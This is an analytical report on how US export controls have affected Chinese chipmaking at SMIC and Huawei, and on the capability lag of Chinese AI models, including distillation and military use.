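The best public evidence on SMIC's N+3 process comes from a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared it under the microscope with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. SMIC fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre and TSMC fits 107.7 million, although N6 uses EUV and N+3 does not. SMIC needed quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC needed only double patterning on N6.

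However, N6 is several generations old. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* concludes that N+3 is still well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. The gap is widest in energy use. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core design, not SMIC's process.

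### What a working chip costs

An essay published by the Asia Society estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process is 40 to 50% more expensive than TSMC's equivalent, with about a third of the yield. If the first figure is the cost of processing a wafer, before any losses, then

relative cost of a working chip = relative wafer cost / relative yield = 1.4 / (1/3) = 4.2

With the higher figure of 50%, a working chip costs SMIC 4.5 times as much as it costs TSMC. If the 40 to 50% already allows for defective chips, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1.5. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, an industry report reposted on a forum, supports the view that it does not, since it gives a "process price" 50% above TSMC's and, separately, an expected yield of about 30%.

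The yield figure may be out of date. DigiTimes was already reporting a yield one third of TSMC's in March 2025, months before Huawei sold the first phones with N+3 chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and the other estimates are second-hand too. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, of a 20% yield for fully working 7-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware gives the same figure for AI chips that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon.

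Yield also depends on the size of the chip. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main accelerator in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. If 20% of the larger dies work, the yield formula gives 38% for the smaller ones, and each wafer produces about three times as many working dies. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank them. Huawei also has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950 than it did for the 910C.

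### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

SMIC's revenue and profit are growing. It ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly tripled its profit to $479 million (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue rose again to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and 90.8% of it came from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

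Most of this growth is weak evidence of progress in advanced chips. SMIC reported a monthly capacity of 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers at the end of September, up from 1.02 million a year earlier (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). By area, that equals about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers used for advanced chips, and only a small part of this capacity is for chips at 7 nanometres or below.

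Estimates of China's advanced chip production disagree. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources as saying that the whole country made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis had estimated, in what it called a conservative forecast, that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

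The two estimates of SMIC's capacity imply different limits on Huawei's production. Wccftech relays a calculation that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would make 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, or 4.8 million a year. That is three times as many accelerators as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, so the bottleneck would have to be something other than SMIC's capacity. With 20,000 wafers a month, the total falls to 1.9 million a year, and the same production lines also make phone processors and other companies' AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage, which fits the lower estimate better.

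The expertise is also spreading to other companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, because the government told it to. Hua Hong should be making several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Controls that name SMIC will restrict less of the industry as the expertise spreads.

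### Huawei's accelerators and the memory shortage

The Ascend 950DT, the stronger of Huawei's two accelerators for 2026, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and comparable memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic, the low precision that developers increasingly use to run models. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and the B300 $40,000, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. These are peak figures. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C, which nearly matches the H100 on paper, delivered 60% of the H100's performance.

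Huawei compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 clusters of 910C chips.

In December 2025 McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and calculated that Nvidia's lead per chip would grow from about 5 times to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Huawei now expects to launch its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). McGuire expected the 960 to be the first Huawei chip to beat the H200, which Nvidia launched in 2024. An earlier launch would narrow the gap he forecast for 2027 but leave Huawei about three years behind. It would not necessarily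 mean more chips, because Huawei admitted at the event where it announced the new schedule that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's expected production in 2026 points to memory as the main limit:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
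| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. Half use no HBM, and the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei markets it for the first stage of answering a query, when a model processes the user's text and bandwidth matters less.

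The evidence on Huawei's accelerators is easiest to connect to a particular rule in the case of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei used Korean HBM until the United States restricted it in December 2024, and then designed an accelerator that could do without it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

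CXMT's ordinary memory is much closer to the frontier. In the teardown, some of the Kirin phones contained it alongside Samsung's memory, and CXMT's chips were roughly one generation behind. Chinese producers are about two generations behind in HBM, which is harder to make.

In the long term, Huawei plans to work around SMIC's limits with LogicFolding, which splits a processor between layers of silicon and bonds them face to face. The company aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre of package by 2031. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, argues in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) that a chip that reaches the required performance is a success, whatever its process is called. That is fair, but foreign firms stack chips too. Using Huawei's way of counting, Ahmad and Wagner got 460 million per square millimetre for an AMD accelerator due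 in 2026, while the first Ascend with LogicFolding is not due until 2030.

### China's own EUV machine

China has at least two EUV projects. In one, a team that includes former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a secure Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it has not made a working chip, according to Reuters sources cited in TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* names precision optics, which ASML gets from Zeiss, as a major obstacle.

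In the other, public project, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source in October 2026 with an output of 15 watts and, it said, 90% Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines have had sources of about 250 watts since the late 2010s. With a weaker source, each exposure takes longer, so the machine processes fewer wafers an hour.

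The experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China may be announcing progress to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. He said China had announced a DUV machine some years earlier, but he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

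### Equipment and older nodes

Chinese toolmakers have advanced fastest outside lithography. Before the controls tightened, they supplied 10 to 15% of the equipment that Chinese chipmakers bought, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. It has reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. CSIS thinks most of these gains are in equipment for older nodes. The Chinese firm Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

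Foreign suppliers therefore still hold about two thirds of the market. Feith (2026) complained in testimony to the US Senate, *AI and the American Dream*, that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japanese and Dutch firms, and from American firms that ship from other countries. Some legal purchases may have helped advanced production directly. Industry sources told CSIS that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, assured American suppliers that they would only make chips less advanced than 14 nanometres, then acquired etching, deposition and inspection tools of the kind SMIC needed. 3DTested reports that SMIC developed N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. SMIC's progress therefore partly reflects what Chinese firms could still buy or had already bought.

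*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China had begun limited production of its own DUV lithography machines by July 2026. SMIC and Huawei, which finances several suppliers, are testing a machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. But *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that its projection lenses were made by Zeiss, although the German firm says ASML is its only customer for lithography optics. Until a Chinese firm can make comparable lenses, production will depend on how many Zeiss lenses Yuliangsheng can obtain.

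The controls mostly don't cover older chips, which are made at what the industry calls mature nodes. China's capacity at these nodes grew four times faster than world demand from 2014 to 2025, and it now has about half of the world's total. This expansion began eight years before the sector-wide controls, so the controls could have caused only the later part of it.

### How much of the delay is due to the controls?

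SMIC was already behind TSMC before the United States restricted it, so its present lag overstates the effect of the controls. The change in that lag is a better measure. The table shows when each company's chips of similar density first reached customers or became publicly known.

| Density of | TSMC | SMIC | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 16 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| TSMC's 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 | 4 |
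| TSMC's N6 | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |
| TSMC's 5 nm | 2020 | 2027 or 2028 (forecast) | 7 to 8 |

The last row is based on two estimates. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for an accelerator in late 2028. Huawei's phones might use N+4 sooner.

The controls made little visible difference to SMIC's lag behind TSMC up to 7 nanometres. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process did not use EUV either, so SMIC could follow the same route. The lag grows at 5 nanometres, where TSMC relied on EUV, which SMIC cannot use. If the forecast is right, the extra delay is about three or four years by 2028. The controls may not account for all of it, since a foundry can fail even with full access to equipment, as the American foundry GlobalFoundries did when it gave up on 7 nanometres in 2018 because of the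 cost.

In 2020 Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The expanded foreign direct product rule cut off its access to TSMC that year, and five years later Huawei's best phone processor had a lower transistor density than the one it had sold in 2020. Without the rule Huawei could have kept buying from TSMC, so the controls caused nearly all of that decline.

The fall in China's output of integrated circuits in 2022 is weak evidence of delay. CSIS notes that it fell by 9.8% "following the imposition of export controls", but the sector-wide controls only began in October of that year, so most of the decline must have come earlier or had other causes.

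### How much of the demand is due to the controls?

China's drive for self-sufficiency also began well before 2022. In 2014 and 2015 the government launched its largest programme for the industry, which has since received an estimated $150 billion of public money. The government aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70% of the chips used in China by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30%.

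After seven years of subsidies, Chinese toolmakers still had a small share of the market because Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign tools, which were better. CSIS argues that the controls gave chipmakers a reason to buy domestic tools, since any Chinese company might now lose its foreign suppliers. Buying a Chinese machine, even a worse one, helped protect a factory against that risk. The toolmaker gained revenue and, more importantly, the chance to learn how its machines failed in production.

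The timing supports this argument, since the domestic share of the equipment market more than doubled after 2021. But the government was also pressing companies to buy Chinese equipment, and the toolmakers had several more years to improve. A stronger test would compare tools that the controls cover with similar tools that they don't, but CSIS doesn't do this. The domestic share rose by 20 to 25 percentage points, which is therefore the most the controls could have added, unless the share would have fallen without them.

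Huawei is the clearest example of both delay and added demand for Chinese chipmakers. It was one of the world's largest buyers of advanced chips, and it had to work with SMIC after it lost TSMC as a supplier. Huawei now also coordinates the Chinese suppliers of DUV machines, a role that a Bernstein analyst quoted by Stanciuc describes as "project management".

### Bought time or a protected market?

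Those who think the controls bought valuable time point to the poor quality of the substitutes. The Asia Society essay argues that Chinese firms had to adopt inferior hardware at a critical moment in the growth of AI, which is what the controls were meant to achieve. Feith adds that China would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips anyway, since it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls. He thinks relaxing the controls would only help that effort.

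Feith's examples show that Beijing needs no provocation to build up an industry. They are weaker evidence about chips, where similar ambitions and a great deal of money had produced disappointing results before the controls. CSIS concludes that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not, and that any advantage they bring may be short-lived. According to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?*, Peter Wennink similarly warned when he ran ASML that China would be forced to develop the most advanced machines itself, though his company also stood to lose sales.

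SMIC's results are consistent with a protected market. It can raise prices despite poor yields because Chinese designers of advanced chips have few other foundries they can use, and the profits help pay for its expansion. Supporters of the controls can argue that high prices also hurt Chinese AI companies, which get fewer and weaker chips for their money.

US controls shield Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, and Beijing now does the same by keeping out most of the H200s that the United States would license. Observers quoted in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. They have an interest in saying so, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests it. If they are right, lifting the controls would end the delay to Chinese chipmaking but would not give foreign suppliers their old customers back.

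The controls delay Chinese chipmaking but also increase demand for Chinese suppliers, and the balance between these effects differs by product. Chinese firms already made usable etching and deposition tools, so restrictions on foreign ones brought them customers fairly quickly. No Chinese firm could offer an EUV machine when the Dutch government began withholding ASML's export licence in 2019, and none can now. HBM is an intermediate case, because CXMT already knew how to make the memory chips that go into the stacks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

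## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI, civilian or military?

On most tests of general ability, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 have been four to eight months behind the best American ones. On everyday tasks that users judge for themselves, the gap is small. These gaps don't directly measure the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with as many chips as they wanted. Individual companies offer more direct evidence. DeepSeek has cut back its chatbot because it lacks computing power, and Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, expects much slower releases if it loses the American chips it rents abroad. There is much less evidence on military AI, the original target of the controls.

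### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's. Analysts usually measure it by how long ago American models first reached the level of today's best Chinese model.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, it measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. For early 2026, it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This also compares the two countries, because the leading open model throughout that period came from a Chinese company.

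CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It then fitted a statistical model in which

chance of solving a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Because the estimate allows for difficulty, models that took different tests can share one scale.

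The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar for hacking skills, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, on Epoch's scale and on a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Stanford University's AI Index relies on votes by users who compare two models' answers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives Stanford's result alongside a newer one from Bloomberg Intelligence.

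| Measured by | Period | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | best on each day | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | best open model on each day | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI, hacking only | mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
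| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Stanford, user votes | March 2026 | best model | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | after a September 2026 release | best models | about 3% |

### Why the answers differ

Epoch's own figures for early 2026 look inconsistent at first. The best open models were on average 8 points below the frontier. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so

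8 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.57 years, or about 7 months

The published lag is shorter, at four months, mostly because Epoch used a lenient test. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag rose to six months. The remaining month of the difference probably arises because the frontier advances in jumps, while the division above assumes steady progress.

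Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.0 at its release on 20 April 2026, about 7.5 points below the frontier, or 6.5 months of progress at the average pace. Its central score was above that of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro (150.3), which led until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so by that comparison the lag was five months. If K2.6 also counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) under the lenient test, the lag falls to 4.3 months, counted from 11 December, when OpenAI retook the lead.

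CAISI estimated an eight-month gap partly because it tested DeepSeek V4, which was weaker than a model Moonshot had released four days earlier. On Epoch's scale, V4 Pro scored 149.2, just under GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old when V4 came out. CAISI also found that V4 performed much like GPT-5. This agreement is useful because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls and has a stake in the answer.

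DeepSeek's own test results would put V4 only about two months behind. The estimates differ because they use different tests. In one mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, where V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a largely private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%. Epoch also finds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. Estimates based on public tests therefore probably understate the lag.

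Two models that differ greatly in hard mathematics can do about equally well in user votes, because most people's questions don't need the strongest model. Stanford's 2.7% is also hard to interpret because the voting site's scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point. If the top score was about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is 40 points, and voters would prefer the better model about 56% of the time. One can't convert Bloomberg's 3% into months either. Bloomberg put the gap at 9% in May, two months after Stanford's 2.7%, so the two percentages clearly measure different things.

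A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year on Epoch's scale, so a gap of 8 points meant a lag of 16 months. At the present pace, the same gap means a lag of seven months. Part of China's apparent catching up since 2024 may therefore reflect faster progress at the frontier rather than a narrower gap in capability.

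All these measures leave out models that American companies have built but not released. Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Z.AI, another Chinese developer, would need almost nine months to match it.

### Where a shortage of chips would bind

A training run needs many chips in one place for weeks or months. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, its main release of January 2026. Suppose that each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, which is a typical figure. On 760 H100s, roughly the size at which the November rule on rented chips begins to apply, the run would take

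5.8 × 10²⁴ / (760 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) = 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 7 months

Training the model would take 17 days with 10,000 H100s. All the computing power available to Chinese firms at the end of 2025 could in theory have trained it in an hour and a half, so for a model of this size the limit is how many chips one company can gather. American developers have used far more computing power on a single model. By Epoch's rough estimate, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 86 times as much.

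Researchers test their ideas in many smaller runs before the final training run. A lab with fewer chips has to test fewer ideas or wait longer for each result. The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from its successes. Outsiders can hardly see this limit because experiments that were never run produce no results to examine.

Serving a model takes chips for as long as people use it, and the chips' memory matters as well as their speed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so running one copy requires at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

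A company that is short of chips can choose whether to prioritise training models or serving customers. If it favours training, its models may keep up on benchmarks while its customers get a slower or more limited service. Measuring only the lag in model capability would then leave out much of the damage from the controls.

### What happened at Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looks like evidence that the shortage hardly matters. It was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot's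 best general model gained 16.7 points on Epoch's scale in the year to July 2026, slightly more than the frontier's 15.

However, Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for the development of Moonshot's K3, according to a report by The Information cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). K3 therefore shows what a Chinese company can do when it finds a way round the controls, but it is weak evidence of what the same company could do with Chinese chips alone.

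K3 also did much worse in some demanding fields. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap in hacking. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target machine, and K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

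A shortage of chips for experiments and reinforcement learning could explain such gaps, but so could a lack of interest. None of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3 covered hacking. When the company upgraded Kimi in October, it deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

The clearest sign of scarcity is the limits DeepSeek placed on its users. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that DeepSeek began restricting conversations on its website and app on 15 November 2026, citing insufficient computing power. Users could no longer continue long conversations after 72 hours of inactivity, and the chatbot would read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of a long document. Many users complained, and some offered to pay for a subscription if DeepSeek would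 lift the limits.

The limits began four days before the November rule took effect, so the rule is unlikely to have caused them. The older restrictions on buying chips are a better explanation. Strong demand must also have contributed, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had become the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. American companies with far more chips also ration heavy users, as Anthropic did when it introduced weekly limits in 2025. The controls make a shortage harder to fix, because DeepSeek can't simply order more Nvidia chips.

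### Two American measures at the same time

The strongest claims about the new rule come from anonymous sources inside the companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story of 26 November, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. It also reports that Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November.

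Moonshot has released models roughly six months apart, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K2.5 scored 7.6 points higher than K2 on Epoch's scale, and K3 scored 9.1 points higher than K2.5. If future gains were of similar size but took a year each, Moonshot would gain about 8 points a year while the frontier gained 14, and would fall roughly five months further behind each year. If a year's work instead produced a proportionally larger gain, each new model would arrive as close to the frontier as before, but Moonshot's lag just before a release would be about six months longer than it is now. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

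All of this depends on Moonshot losing its overseas access completely, which the rule does not require because it allows for licences and has a size threshold.

Z.AI's GLM-5.5 has already been delayed, and one of the sources said that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The chip rule is not the main known cause. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking accounts that they suspect of distillation, which would have slowed Z.AI even if the Commerce Department had done nothing. The source expected the chip rule to delay the launch further, from the end of the year to early 2027 or beyond.

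Moonshot has reportedly responded to the blocking by turning to Google's and Meta's models for distillation (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). That may limit the harm to Moonshot until those companies tighten their own safeguards.

The two measures probably reinforce each other. A lab that can copy good answers needs less computing power to find them by trial and error, so losing access to those answers makes chips more valuable to it. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it. Researchers might look at companies that depend heavily on either chips or distillation, but not both, or at symptoms specific to each measure. Usage limits like DeepSeek's point to a lack of chips, since distillation helps a company build a model but not run it for customers.

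### Can efficiency and distillation replace chips?

Those who doubt that the controls work can point to how little computing power Chinese developers have needed. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's scale and Grok 4 scored 146.9, although Grok 4 took 86 times as many operations to train, by Epoch's estimates. Grok 4 was six months older and the estimate of its training operations is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in the computing power used.

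Gupta, Walker and Reddie made an early version of this case in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). They examined Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent language model powered by Nvidia's H20 chips, and argued that more efficient software had eroded the advantage that the United States expected from its controls. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence at the time, so the Tencent case shows that the legal limits left a useful chip on the market, but not that limits on hardware must fail.

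Some of the efficiency comes from how models handle long texts. Standard language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. A more efficient method compares each token with only the k most relevant earlier ones, which takes about n × k comparisons. For a text of 100,000 tokens and a k of 2,000, the number falls from 5 billion to 200 million, although choosing the relevant tokens also takes some computation. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, said Chinese labs found such methods because they had less computing power (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). That is plausible, but the labs had reason to look for savings even without a shortage, because cheaper models win customers.

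American officials think distillation explains much of the rest. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions" from American models since 2024. They alleged that this let DeepSeek understate its training costs, which it had put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' answers. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too.

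The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's poor hacking results support the accusations against Moonshot. A model that learns from another's answers would learn little in fields where the other refuses to answer. But K3's results would be just as poor if Moonshot had neglected hacking, so they can't show whether the accusations are true.

Supporters of the controls can reply that efficiency helps whoever has more chips. In simplified form,

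effective computing power = hardware × efficiency

If American developers have five times the hardware, a method that makes Chinese training five times as efficient brings the two level only until the Americans adopt it too. Chinese labs publish many of their methods along with their models, while the leading American labs keep most of theirs secret, so American labs probably learn from Chinese ones faster than the reverse. American companies can also distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, and scaling01 thinks Anthropic did this to make Claude Fable 5.

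Distillation is also limited as a way of overtaking American labs, because a Chinese lab can't copy a model before getting access to it and still needs chips to train and run the copy. But following is easier than leading, because the leader has already found out what works. Chinese developers could therefore stay a fairly steady distance behind even with far fewer chips, which is roughly what Epoch's data show.

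A steady lag could mean that the controls have had little effect, or that they have stopped Chinese developers from catching up. Trends in the lag don't settle the question either. AISI found that open models' lag in hacking fell from between six and ten months in most of 2025 to between four and seven in 2026, while Epoch found that their general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Chinese developers' behaviour is better evidence that chips matter to them. They have paid large sums to rent American chips abroad, and at least one expects to slow down without them.

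### Military users

In *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu studied 24 public Chinese military contracts from 2020, before the sector-wide controls. They identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The Chinese military therefore depended on foreign designs, as the case for the controls assumed.

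Later records suggest that the controls did not end these purchases. In January 2024, a Reuters review of tender documents found that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips over the previous year. One military organisation in Wuxi had asked for three A100s and one H100. A tender is a request to buy, so it doesn't always prove that the chips were delivered.

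Strict limits on bulk supply can slow the training of large models, but they will do little to stop a laboratory that needs only a handful of chips. The November rule covers only large clusters, and a smuggler can carry four chips in a suitcase. Many military uses, such as recognising objects in a drone's camera images, need only modest hardware once the model is trained.

The armed forces can rely on civilian companies for large models. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek. Open weights make this easy, because a military user can download the model and run it on its own computers without asking the developer. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack on a company network. The test network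 had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

If the controls slow military AI, they may do so mostly by slowing the civilian models it draws on. The closest public measure of that delay is AISI's finding that Chinese models lag by four to seven months in hacking. That finding covers only one military skill and doesn't measure how long the armed forces take to adopt a new model.

Chinese military researchers have also used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* notes that this sidesteps the logic of the export controls. Researchers who need only a model's answers can get them from an American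 data centre without importing the chips that run it.

Papers and patents are a poor guide to what soldiers use. Researchers may exaggerate the military value of their work to attract funding, and many of their systems may never leave the laboratory. Public sources can also understate military use, because secrecy makes the most important programmes the least likely to appear in tenders or journals. None of these sources gives the number of chips the Chinese armed forces hold, or compares their progress with what they would have achieved without the controls.

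## Do firms cut off from foreign technology innovate more or less?

Chinese manufacturers that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 later did more research and filed more patents than similar firms. Some studies of the Entity List, which cuts a company off from far more, find that listed firms patent more, while others find that they patent less. The result seems to depend partly on whether a firm had been working with American inventors. There is less evidence on finances, but it suggests that listing makes many firms considerably smaller.

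### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Comparing Huawei's research spending before and after BIS listed it in 2019 doesn't show whether the listing raised or lowered that spending, because nobody can observe what Huawei would have spent otherwise. Its spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025). But that was growth of only 12% a year, down from 19% a year between 2015 and 2018.

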